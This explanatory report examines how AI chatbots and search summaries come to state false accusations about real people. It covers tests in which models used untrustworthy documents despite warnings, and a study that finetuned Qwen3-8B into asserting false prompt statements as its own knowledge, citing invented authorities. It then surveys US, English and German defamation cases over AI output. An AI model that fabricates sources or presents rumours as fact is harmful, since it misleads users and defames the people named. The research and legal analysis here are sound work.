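An obvious safeguard is to tell the model to ignore unreliable pages. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested this in August 2025. They had GPT-4o write documents in the style of sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *The New York Times*, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and "Unknown", a category of rambling, unattributed conspiracy texts. The documents were about 600 invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could already know the answers. Each document carried a web address from its supposed source, and the researchers mixed in irrelevant web pages, as a search engine might.

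There were three tasks, all with a warning to discard untrustworthy sources:

- In the first, only one document contained the answer, and it was an unreliable one. The model was supposed to reply "I don't know".
- In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures, and the model had to choose the reliable one.
- In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document. It failed if a fact found only in the unreliable one affected the summary.

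The error rates for the "Unknown" texts, which the second and third tasks paired with *The New York Times*, varied considerably from task to task.

| Model | Only the bad source has the answer | The two sources conflict | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 43.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 5.7% | 31.3% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 4.7% | 42.3% |
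| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The three models that reason at length before answering (o4-mini, o3 and Gemini) did well when sources conflicted, so they could evidently distinguish a newspaper from a conspiracy text. Yet OpenAI's two, o4-mini and o3, used the conspiracy text almost every time it was their only source. A search for an obscure person resembles the task with only one source, because if the only page about Mara Ellison is a forum thread, no newspaper report will contradict it.

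Gemini's reasoning in one summary task gives some idea of how this happens. It first classed a fan fiction page as creative writing, not a factual source. Gemini then wrote in its draft that the invented agency might run grant programmes, a detail found only in the story, and named a programme in the final version. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeatedly saw the model stop applying its own warning as its reasoning went on.

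Reddit was the hardest source to keep out of a summary. When the other document was in the style of *The New York Times*, facts that appeared only in the Reddit-style document influenced 86.7% of o3's summaries and 63.3% of Gemini's. Some of this is defensible, because Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy. But models should be careful with a Reddit thread that accuses a private person.

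They also used 413 pairs of real news articles, each with a Reuters report and an article on the same subject from an unreliable site. Into each pair they inserted a harmless contradiction about someone mentioned in both articles, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 28.8% of the time. Gemini failed 24.0% of the time, but it replied "I don't know" in 22% of cases, so it must rarely have repeated the unreliable version. An "I don't know" is much better for a user than GPT-4o's kind of error.

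The first task's results may somewhat overstate the problem for rumours. The researchers counted any failure to abstain as an error, presumably including answers that were honest about their source, such as "an anonymous post puts the budget at $9 billion". The questions in that task were also about numbers such as budgets, and models may be more cautious about crimes. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier and are now several generations old. Newer ones have probably improved, but the models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) still made a similar mistake.

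### Adopting a claim or attributing it

Besides abstaining, a model can respond safely to a doubtful page by reporting the claim and saying where it came from, without presenting it as fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, from November 2026, measured the difference between attributing a claim and asserting it, though for a different purpose. The researchers wanted a model for safety tests that would treat any false statement in its instructions as its own knowledge. They put a statement in a marked part of the prompt and counted a success only if the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt.

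The ordinary Qwen3-8B did this in 9% of responses to simple questions. When its responses agreed with a false statement, they nearly always cited the statement's source. After the finetuning described earlier, on documents about other facts, the rate rose to 65% with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000. The trained model's responses sometimes cited made-up authorities to support the false statement and dismissed the true account as outdated.

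So this model normally attributed claims to their sources, and training could remove most of that habit. A developer who rewarded short, confident answers might weaken it by accident, since "according to a forum post" adds length and sounds unsure. The trained models still attributed claims more often when the claims concerned events after their training data ended, because the models had no earlier information about those events. Many searches about people concern recent news, so attribution might be more common there. The study used small models, general facts and statements placed in the system prompt, so applying its findings to search results about named people is a guess.

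### What search does better

The strongest argument for retrieval is that errors can be corrected quickly, because a search-based answer can change as soon as the pages it draws on or the company's rules do. Brian Hood, the whistleblower whom ChatGPT falsely described as an offender, had to wait for OpenAI to release an updated version. Browning reports that he never filed the lawsuit he had threatened, partly because that version got his role right. In a suit against Google, the musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that an AI Overview falsely tied him to criminal offences and led to the cancellation of a concert. Search Engine Journal reports that the false summary no longer appears.

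Battle fared worse, as did the court reporter Martin Bernklau, and false answers about Bernklau came back after three days. A company can suppress one answer without fixing what caused it, so a slightly different query may produce it again. New pages also don't automatically displace old ones. The SEC's 2020 notice about Grybniak still correctly records what the regulator alleged at the time, but anyone who reads only that notice will not learn how the case ended.

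Errors are easier to prove afterwards when an answer shows its sources than when it comes from the model's parameters alone. Anyone can compare Grok's alleged answer with the SEC's release, but nobody outside OpenAI can make the equivalent check for Hood. Visible sources do less to prevent harm, because a recruiter who reads "Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison" may not open the link, or may see the name on the Wikipedia page and take it as confirmation.

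On balance, search probably helps people who have plenty of accurate coverage, provided nobody else in that coverage has a similar name or a worse role in the events. It helps much less when the only page about a person is a rumour, and it can lead the model to repeat an accusation that it would never have produced alone.

### When an answer becomes a source

A false answer in a private chat may reach only one reader, but if that reader posts it, other systems can find it. According to Browning, the activist Robby Starbuck learned of allegedly false statements by Meta's chatbot from a screenshot on X. The screenshot had more than 600 views by the time he sued. The clickbait site that Binns and Edwards discuss may have published a model's output directly.

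Suppose a chatbot changes "prosecutors allege that Ellison took bribes" to "Ellison took bribes", and a blogger copies it. Once a search engine indexes the blog post, the next chatbot that looks up Ellison can find the accusation stated as fact and repeat the page accurately. An investigator who saw only the second answer would blame a false source, although the error began when the first chatbot left out "prosecutors allege that". If ten other sites copy the post, the second chatbot seems to have eleven sources, although they all derive from one bad summary.

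Even a small error rate matters if summaries are made from other summaries. If each one drops the marker with probability *q*, the chance that it survives *n* rounds of copying is

`(1 − q)^n`

With a made-up *q* of 0.1, the marker has a 59% chance of surviving five rounds. The formula assumes that a lost marker never returns, which is roughly right when each writer sees only the previous version. A writer who goes back to the prosecutor's statement can restore the marker, so links to original documents slow the loss.

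The copies may also enter a later model's training data. Graf and colleagues' estimate for reader comments suggests that any single copy is unlikely to be included. A claim that spreads to hundreds of pages is much more likely to be included, and the agreement among the copies could then count in its favour, as it did for Li and colleagues' invented newspapers.

The same loop can also spread corrections, as it did when the press covered the original error about Bernklau. But such coverage has to mention the accusation to deny it. Articles about *Battle v. Microsoft* put the lecturer's name next to the word "terrorist", so a system that summarises them must again distinguish the two men.

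## Defamation suits in the United States

In the United States, the usual legal claim over a false accusation in a chatbot's output is defamation. Each state has its own defamation law, and the US Constitution limits all of them to protect free speech. Roughly, the plaintiff has to prove a false and damaging statement of fact, publication, fault and harm. Judges developed these rules for people and newspapers, and some fit language models better than others.

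### What the plaintiff has to prove

A statement of fact is one that a reasonable reader would take as a claim about what actually happened, so it doesn't matter whether a model can intend to assert anything. Small errors don't make a statement defamatory if its gist is true. If Mara Ellison, the invented councillor, took €4,000 in bribes, an answer that says she took €5,000 does not defame her.

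Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. A private chat is enough if the user is not the subject. If Ellison enters her own name and nobody else sees the answer, there is no publication. Courts generally presume that somebody read a newspaper article, but a chatbot may write a different answer for the next user, so a screenshot of Ellison's own chat is weak evidence of what others saw.

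The level of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person generally has to show negligence, meaning the company took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to show actual malice, which the Supreme Court defined in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) as knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite the name, actual malice does not require ill will. The plaintiff must prove it with clear and convincing evidence. The plaintiff must also show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, and so has to look for it among the company's employees.

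Harm can be lost business, a damaged reputation or distress. Many states presume harm for some grave accusations, such as that a person committed a crime. Lawyers call this defamation per se.

### Rumours, questions and "what if"

Attributing an accusation to somebody else is usually no defence. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, treats a person who repeats a defamatory statement much like the person who first made it. If a newspaper prints "neighbours say that Ellison took bribes" and she took none, the newspaper can be liable even though the neighbours did say so.

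The main exception covers fair and accurate reports of official proceedings. If prosecutors have charged Ellison with bribery, a chatbot that answers "prosecutors allege that Ellison took bribes" is probably within this exception, but one that answers "Ellison took bribes" is not. Sergii Grybniak alleges a similar change in his suits, which concern answers that he says turned a regulator's accusation into a court ruling. The exception does not cover a rumour from a forum, so a developer may face a claim even if its chatbot carefully attributes the rumour to the forum, although that is more honest than stating it as fact.

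Courts give questions more latitude than statements. In Chapin v. Knight-Ridder (1993), a federal appeals court held that a question can be defamatory only if readers would reasonably take it as asserting a false fact. Under this test, "Did Ellison take bribes?" often won't be defamatory, but "Why did Ellison take bribes?" implies that she did. Hypotheticals probably work the same way. The Supreme Court held in Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990) that calling a statement an opinion does not protect it if it implies a false fact. By that reasoning, "What if the €4,000 that Ellison banked in March was a bribe?" could defame her if there was no such payment.

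Somebody can therefore lawfully ask a question about Ellison on a forum, and a chatbot may turn it into a defamatory answer. In that case no one who wrote on the forum has defamed her, so the chatbot's developer is the only possible defendant.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The first of the AI cases to go forward began on 3 May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun news site AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary. The summary falsely stated that the suit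 accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money as the foundation's treasurer.

Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and the complaint did not mention him, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. According to a brief his lawyers filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the court refused on 11 January 2024 to dismiss the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* notes that Judge Tracie Cason gave no detailed reasons. The two sides then gathered evidence. On 19 May 2025, Cason found against Walters on every element that mattered and granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

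Cason held that the answer had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms warned of errors. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and he did not believe the answer.

On negligence, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make false statements. Cason answered that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company was, which is strict liability, not negligence. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this.

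Cason also classed Walters as a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he had to show actual malice. In her order, as quoted by the think tank AEI, she wrote that he had "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer would probably be false.

Walters conceded in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual losses. He also had not requested a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages.

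OpenAI won, but the result is little guide to how stronger cases would end. Any one of these grounds would have been enough to defeat the claim, and Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, calls them relatively conventional. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who thinks Walters should never have sued, still sees a problem in the negligence ruling. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on his blog, he writes that if a court measures care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets its own standard.

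### Starbuck against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had generated the false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Feiner reports in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* that the two sides settled that August and that Starbuck became an adviser to Meta. No court ruled on his defamation claim.

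Starbuck sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes that this case seems to involve a different model and largely different false statements. The complaint lists 22 answers from 14 August to 17 October 2025, in which Google's AI allegedly accused him of sexual assault, invented a criminal record and described abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. He says all of them are false, and Google has not argued that any is true.

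Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 about answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, but those answers are background to his suit against Google, and he is not seeking damages for them. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) is therefore slightly inaccurate in describing the suit as one about Bard.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the suit. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. As Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware requires only that success be possible, whereas federal courts require it to be plausible. Google had also accepted, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that.

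To show publication, Starbuck pointed to two unnamed people who had asked him about output they had received from Google's AI. He also alleged that his children and colleagues had received false answers, and that the AI had generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google replied that Starbuck wanted the court to treat the AI as a habitual source of falsehoods and yet believe it on this point. Adams said that accepting this objection would mean assuming in Google's favour that the AI's output was never true, when it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and had counted correctly.

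Google relied on Walters, but Adams distinguished it because Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew, and Adams had no such record. Delaware law also does not require a plaintiff to prove that the reader believed the statement.

The parties agreed, for purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice. He relied partly on two letters he had sent to Google's legal department before any of the 22 answers, and partly on the AI's description of itself. According to the complaint, it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Google said that leading prompts had produced this, but Adams would not assume so. She thought it possible that the AI could examine its own design, therefore knew that Google had built it to defame people like Starbuck, and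 had reported this accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be", she would not reject it before the parties had gathered evidence.

This is a defensible reading of Delaware's pleading rules, but it is very unlikely to be an accurate account of language models. A model's description of its own design is predicted text like any other answer, and it can be wrong even on simple matters. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, although its internal steps were different. A model also cannot count the people it has misled unless the company connects it to records of their chats. Without those records, it can only guess. The figure of 2,843,917 is therefore probably another hallucination, unless Google's logs turn out to contain it.

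The remaining dispute was about harm. Google argued that Tennessee law, which does not presume harm, should apply because Starbuck lives there. Adams found that she didn't need to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as harm and Starbuck had said he feared that somebody might attack him or his family over the accusations.

### Keene and Wolf River

James Keene is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. While serving a sentence for a drug offence, Keene agreed to befriend another prisoner, a suspected serial killer, and try to get a confession from him. The television series *Black Bird* dramatised this story. Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews displayed false statements about him, in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and later that it was for murdering three women. One answer cited Wikipedia, but according to the complaint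 the Wikipedia article did not contain this claim.

In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of Keene's suit against Google proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint that Keene filed on 14 October. The complaint omits an exhibit that Keene says the court had dismissed and adds new answers from June to September 2026. One repeated the claim that he was serving life without parole. Others called him a drug and gun dealer, a former drug "kingpin" and someone sentenced over a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says that he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin. Google had not responded when the report appeared, a day after the filing.

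The newer answers are harder to sue over than the statement about a life sentence. Because Keene was in prison for a drug offence, Google may argue that their gist is true, and the dispute would then be about words such as "weapons" and "kingpin". Keene also needs to clarify how much money he is claiming. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page but "$250.000.000" in a later paragraph, which is a hundred times as much if the full stops are meant as commas.

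Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, says it lost contracts because of the AI Overview about a supposed lawsuit by the attorney general. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that the company is seeking between $110 million and $210 million, that the case moved from state to federal court, and that the allegations remain unproven. If customers did cancel because of the overview, Wolf River has a measurable loss and readers who believed the answer, both of which Walters lacked. It may also find it easier to prove fault if the court treats it as a private business rather than a public figure.

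### Whether disclaimers defeat a claim

AI companies tell their users that answers may be wrong. In January 2026, Google argued before a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because of such notices (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Goldman points out that if courts accept this argument, hardly any suit of this kind can succeed.

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who keeps count of these cases, argued against this defence in a 2023 article. John Goldberg, a tort law specialist at Harvard, sets out the argument in a review for Jotwell: newspaper readers also know that newspapers sometimes get things wrong, but this does not stop them from taking a particular story as fact or the newspaper from being liable for it. In Volokh's view, a disclaimer in the terms of use does not help a company if a reasonable reader would still take the answer as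 factual.

There are good reasons to think that readers take chatbots' statements as fact. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, note that chatbots often get facts right, that their false stories look like true ones, even including invented quotations from real newspapers, and that many people don't know how the systems work. A general disclaimer doesn't help readers tell true sentences from false ones, because it appears beside both.

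Walters does not settle the dispute, because Riehl had much more than a general notice. ChatGPT had displayed a message that it could not read the document it then summarised, and he had another copy of the complaint to check. An employer who looks up a job applicant and sees an AI Overview has neither such a message nor a document to check. In Keene's case, Durkin treated whether any disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. Adams likewise said that she needed to know the notice's wording, how prominent it was and who had seen it.

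Even a disclaimer that fails as a complete defence may reduce the damages a plaintiff can recover. Goldberg expects judges and some juries to doubt that an answer caused much harm if the reader had a prominent warning to check it.

### Whether notice followed by repetition shows actual malice

According to another AEI analysis, OpenAI argued in Walters that nobody at the company knew of the answer before Riehl saw it, let alone that it was probably false. That will be true of nearly every false answer the first time a model gives it, but the argument is weaker once the person concerned has written to the company about it.

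Volokh does not think a company shows actual malice merely by running a program it knows will sometimes produce falsehoods. But he thinks a jury could probably find actual malice if a public figure told the company about a particular false statement and provided compelling evidence, and the company did nothing even though it could fix the problem.

Google argued that Starbuck had not disclosed what his letters said, that they reached its lawyers rather than the engineers responsible for its AI, and that he had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams rejected these arguments for now, partly because the team managing such a system could well include the legal department. But Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people responsible knew, or strongly suspected, that the statements were false.

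He sent the letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first answer in his list is from 14 August, which left the company only two days after the second letter to correct its model. His case is stronger for the answers from October, although some of those contain new accusations, such as a false story that he had shot a man in the leg. A company may not know from a letter about one false claim that the next will be false, but several reports of invented crimes about the same man give it good reason to distrust whatever its model writes about him.

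Keene's allegations are a clearer test of this point. He says that he complained in May 2025, that Google privately apologised for an unknown error in its AI, and that in June 2026 an AI Overview still contained the claim that he had received a life sentence. If he can prove this, Google will have to explain what it tried in the intervening year. Evidence of serious but failed attempts to fix the error would make recklessness hard to show. Goldman reads the Walters decision as implying that working to reduce hallucinations in general rules out actual malice. But Walters had never asked for a correction, so Cason did not have to consider a company that ignored such a request.

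### Whether it matters how somebody asked

Feiner reports that Google has accused Starbuck of misusing developer tools to produce the answers.

The first is about publication. An answer that only the plaintiff has seen does not lower anyone else's opinion of him, even if he asked innocently. Starbuck therefore needs to show that other people received the statements, and his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two unnamed people would eventually have to be named and questioned.

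Second, many loaded prompts are written in good faith. Somebody who tells a chatbot to write a story in which Ellison takes bribes can hardly claim to have learned anything about her. But a recruiter who wrongly thinks Ellison has a conviction, and asks for a short summary of it, might well believe a false answer because it confirms what they already thought. A reasonable test would be whether that user had reason to take the answer as fact, with the wording of the prompt counted as part of the evidence.

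Riehl's case lies in between. He wasn't trying to produce an accusation against Walters, but he kept asking after ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, which made the resulting summary less credible to him.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for content that somebody else provides. If a forum user posts that Ellison took bribes, she can generally sue the user but not the forum, although a newspaper that printed the same text as a letter could be liable.

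Volokh argues that this protection will usually not cover a language model, because the program composes the answer itself, even if it learned from other people's texts. Goldberg finds this argument persuasive. The Hoover Institution's description of a talk with Volokh, *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), says without qualification that the protection does not cover AI-generated content.

Henderson and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that the answer depends on how a system works. They separately consider a model straight out of pretraining, a system that only quotes, one that retrieves pages and one trained on human feedback. The operator of a system that copies a forum post word for word, with a link, can fairly argue that the content belongs to the forum user. But if the system drops "prosecutors allege", or merges two people as Bing did with the two men named Battle, the system itself has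 made the damaging change.

Courts have said little about this so far. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it moved to dismiss Starbuck's suit. The closest ruling that lawyers cite is Bouck, an advertising case. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains that the judge let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The ruling came at an early stage and does not bind other courts.

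### How much liability there should be

Private people may be able to win without first sending a warning. Under the Supreme Court's 1974 decision in Gertz v. Robert Welch, a private person suing over a matter of public concern can recover for actual injury by proving negligence. Volokh compares an AI company to a manufacturer whose badly designed product injures somebody. A plaintiff might show, for example, that the company unreasonably left out a workable feature for checking answers. The plaintiff in Walters offered no such better design and instead attacked the release of ChatGPT as a whole.

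Volokh also worries that liability could become crushing, make chatbots less useful or favour big companies that can afford it. He considers but rejects a new privilege for people who pass on preliminary information in good faith, like the one that protects reports of suspected child abuse. Officials who receive such a report know that they have to investigate it, but chatbot users are often less cautious about an answer.

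Goldberg, whose reply Volokh quotes at length in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, agrees with most of this but thinks there may be too little liability. He says a private person has a strong claim if they can prove that an employer turned them down after a chatbot invented an accusation. But a private person who hears from a friend that a certain question produces a false accusation, and doesn't know who else has seen it, will struggle to prove that it caused any harm. Goldberg also thinks Congress may protect AI companies after they lose a few cases, as it protected internet companies in the 1990s.

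Most victims probably resemble Goldberg's second person, because they seldom learn who has asked about them. Notifying the company would help such a person prove fault, but it would not identify anyone who had read the claim.

Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability. They want the law to reward technical measures that make models more trustworthy, which requires judges to understand how a system produced its answer. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is wary of new statutes written for AI and argues that general principles such as tort law, developed case by case, can handle the technology. The suits so far fit this view fairly well, since judges have resolved each motion with ordinary defamation rules. A case in which the plaintiff has evidence of both harm and notice will be a harder test.

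### What the suits reveal about causes

Defamation suits in the United States have so far revealed very little about how rumours and hypotheticals about real people become claims that language models assert. The complaints rest mainly on screenshots and on chatbots' statements about themselves, and the courts have not needed to explain how the chatbots produced their answers.

Both sides also have legal reasons to favour a particular account of where the accusation came from. In *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, a Reason post on a Utah man's suit over an AI Overview, Volokh observes that plaintiffs in these cases usually say that the AI composed the accusation and did not copy it from an inaccurate web page. They may well be right, but a plaintiff who admitted that a web page had made the accusation first would give the company an argument under Section 230. The company would benefit from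 finding such a page.

The Walters case comes closest to a controlled comparison. ChatGPT summarised the complaint correctly when Riehl pasted in the text and invented an accusation when he gave only a link, so the lack of a source probably mattered most. ChatGPT may have produced Walters's name because he was a media spokesman for the foundation, and his name would often have appeared near the foundation's in training text. Henderson and two colleagues describe a similar error about one of them, Mark Lemley. An early version of ChatGPT falsely said that a court had found him liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suspect that the model linked his name to trade secrets because he has written academic articles about them.

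The life sentence falsely attributed to Keene matches that of the other prisoner in his story. This looks like the role swap in the answers about the court reporter Martin Bernklau, although Keene's complaint doesn't establish that a swap occurred. The 22 answers in Starbuck's case look more like invention, because they contain many unrelated accusations against him and he alleges that the AI made up sources for them.

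Discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, could replace some of this guesswork.

| Company record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Logs of prompts and answers | Who besides the plaintiff received the false statement, and what they had asked |
| Pages fetched for an answer | Whether the system misread a page, merged two people or had no source |
| Training documents that name the plaintiff | Whether any of them made the accusation or only mentioned it near the name |
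| Complaints and internal messages about them | Who knew of the error, when, and what they could have changed |
| Internal accuracy tests | How often the system accuses people falsely, and whether an available fix would have reduced this |

The last of these could supply the standard of care that Walters failed to provide. TechHelp cites a May 2026 preprint that found 11% of 98,020 factual claims in AI Overviews to be unsupported. A plaintiff could ask whether Google had measured a similar rate and whether it was higher for claims about people.

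Discovery does not guarantee an explanation, however. Walters's case reached discovery, but the evidence that decided it concerned OpenAI's general efforts to reduce errors, not the origin of one sentence about him. Courts often let companies keep technical records confidential, and a settlement like Meta's can end a case before anyone produces them. If a plaintiff did obtain a saved copy of the model, the original prompt and the fetched pages, an expert could rerun the prompt with one page removed at a time to see which removal makes the accusation disappear.

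## Defamation and data protection law in Europe

People in Europe can challenge a false answer under defamation law, or its local equivalent, and under data protection law, which played no part in the American suits. Defamation claims are easier in one respect than in America, because a claimant in England doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless or knew the statement was false, and a German court can forbid someone to repeat a false statement without finding fault. The outcome therefore depends more on what the words convey.

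### How English courts grade an accusation

English law, like American law, treats someone who repeats an accusation much as if they had made it. Under this repetition rule, which Lord Devlin explained in Lewis v Daily Telegraph (1964), a publisher can't defend a libel that begins "it is rumoured that" by proving that the rumour existed.

Reporting that someone is under investigation alleges less than repeating a rumour that they are guilty. In Lewis, newspapers had reported that the fraud squad was looking into a company, and the House of Lords held that this could not by itself mean the company was guilty of fraud. In Chase v News Group Newspapers (2002), the Court of Appeal distinguished three levels of meaning, which English lawyers still use. The examples below are about Mara Ellison, the invented councillor.

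| Chase level | Typical example | What a defence of truth has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1: guilt | "Ellison took bribes" or "neighbours say that Ellison took bribes" | She took bribes |
| 2: reasonable grounds to suspect | "Police have good reason to suspect Ellison of taking bribes" | There were such grounds |
| 3: grounds to investigate | "Auditors are examining payments to Ellison" | There was reason to investigate |

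A judge decides what single meaning an ordinary reader would take from the whole text, so the same phrase can fall at different levels in different articles. If a chatbot turns the auditors' inquiry into "Ellison took bribes", the allegation moves from the lowest level to the highest, and the developer would have to prove far more than the auditors claimed.

Other people's suspicions don't normally prove a level 2 meaning. Chase concerned an article in *The Sun* about an investigation of a children's nurse. The newspaper tried to show that there had been reasonable grounds to suspect her, but the court rejected the attempt. A publisher generally has to point to something the claimant did and can't rely on other people's accusations. A developer's defence would therefore be no stronger with ten forum threads about Ellison than with one.

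A question can amount to an allegation of guilt, the most serious level of defamatory meaning. In 2012, Twitter users falsely identified Lord McAlpine, a former Conservative treasurer, as the unnamed politician in a BBC report on child abuse. Sally Bercow, a well-known user of the site, tweeted a question asking why he was "trending" and added the words "innocent face". The High Court held in McAlpine v Bercow (2013) that her tweet meant he was guilty. The tweet didn't mention abuse, but her readers knew about the BBC report and could infer the accusation.

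A denial often helps a publisher defend a defamation claim. In Charleston v News Group Newspapers (1995), the House of Lords considered a page with a sensational headline and faked photographs of two actors. The article said the photographs were fake, and the court assumed that a reasonable reader would read the article. A web page can therefore be lawful because it contains a denial, but a model trained on the page could still learn the accusation if disclaimers about real people work as they did in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

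No UK court had given judgment in a libel claim over AI-generated content by November 2025, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). A claimant would have to sue within a year and, under the Defamation Act 2013, show serious harm to their reputation. They might meet that test if an employer read the AI's answer before turning them down for a job, but may not if only one stranger read it.

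### Conjecture, questions and autocomplete in Germany

German courts first ask whether a statement is one of fact or opinion. LG München I explains in its AI Overviews judgment that a statement of fact is one that evidence can prove or disprove, and that people don't have to tolerate damaging falsehoods about them. Opinions have wider protection, and a conclusion that the average reader would recognise as conjecture generally counts as an opinion. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1991 that genuine questions deserve protection similar to that of opinions, whereas a rhetorical question is treated as the statement it implies.

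An implied accusation is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers can hardly avoid inferring from the text. Under a broader rule, a writer would have to anticipate and reject every conclusion that somebody might reach.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied this approach to a search engine in 2013 (case VI ZR 269/12). A businessman and his company complained that Google's autocomplete offered "Scientology" and "fraud" after his name, and he said he had nothing to do with either. The lower courts had found no claim in the suggestions that he did. The Federal Court disagreed and treated the mere pairing of his name with these words as a claim about him, because users would expect some factual connection between them.

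The court also held Google responsible for the suggestions because its own program had formed them from users' searches. But Google normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The court sent the case back to the judges in Cologne to apply this rule.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The Munich case also began with an autocomplete suggestion. The claimants are a publishing house with 12 imprints and an online shop, and an affiliated company that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, somebody typed the shop's name into Google and accepted its suggestion to add "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The AI Overview began with "Yes" and falsely linked the publishers to businesses that trapped customers in unwanted subscriptions. A second search six days later produced a similar answer.

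Both overviews cited a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other businesses or described the frequent name changes alleged in the overview.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same claims, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. By then, some searches had begun to produce a different overview, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business mentioned in a similar context.

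On 28 May, the court granted most of the injunction. The main dispute was over which kind of liability applied to Google. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that German courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which are liable only after somebody notifies them of an obvious violation. A direct interferer causes the violation itself. The Munich judges put Google in this category because the overview organised the material in its own words and contained claims that were in none of the sources.

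The judges also thought the reasons for protecting ordinary search did not apply to AI overviews. People need search engines to use the web, but they don't need AI summaries. A search company can't easily investigate whether strangers' pages are true, but Google could compare its overview with the pages it was based on. And if Google were not liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the linked pages had not made the accusation.

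Google argued that users know AI answers can be wrong and can check the links. The judges replied that somebody who makes a false statement is still liable even if further research would disprove it. German press law protects people against misleading front pages because many readers never open the newspaper. The overview was complete in itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

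This differs from the English approach in Charleston, where the court assumed that people read past the headline. But Google's links led to other people's pages, which an English court might not treat as part of the same publication, and those pages did not contain a correction.

The court classed the statement that a publisher was "known for" dubious practices as an opinion, but prohibited the statement because it relied on a false connection with other companies. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it. Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true. It pointed to customer complaints on review sites, but the judges did not accept unverified reviews by unknown users as proof.

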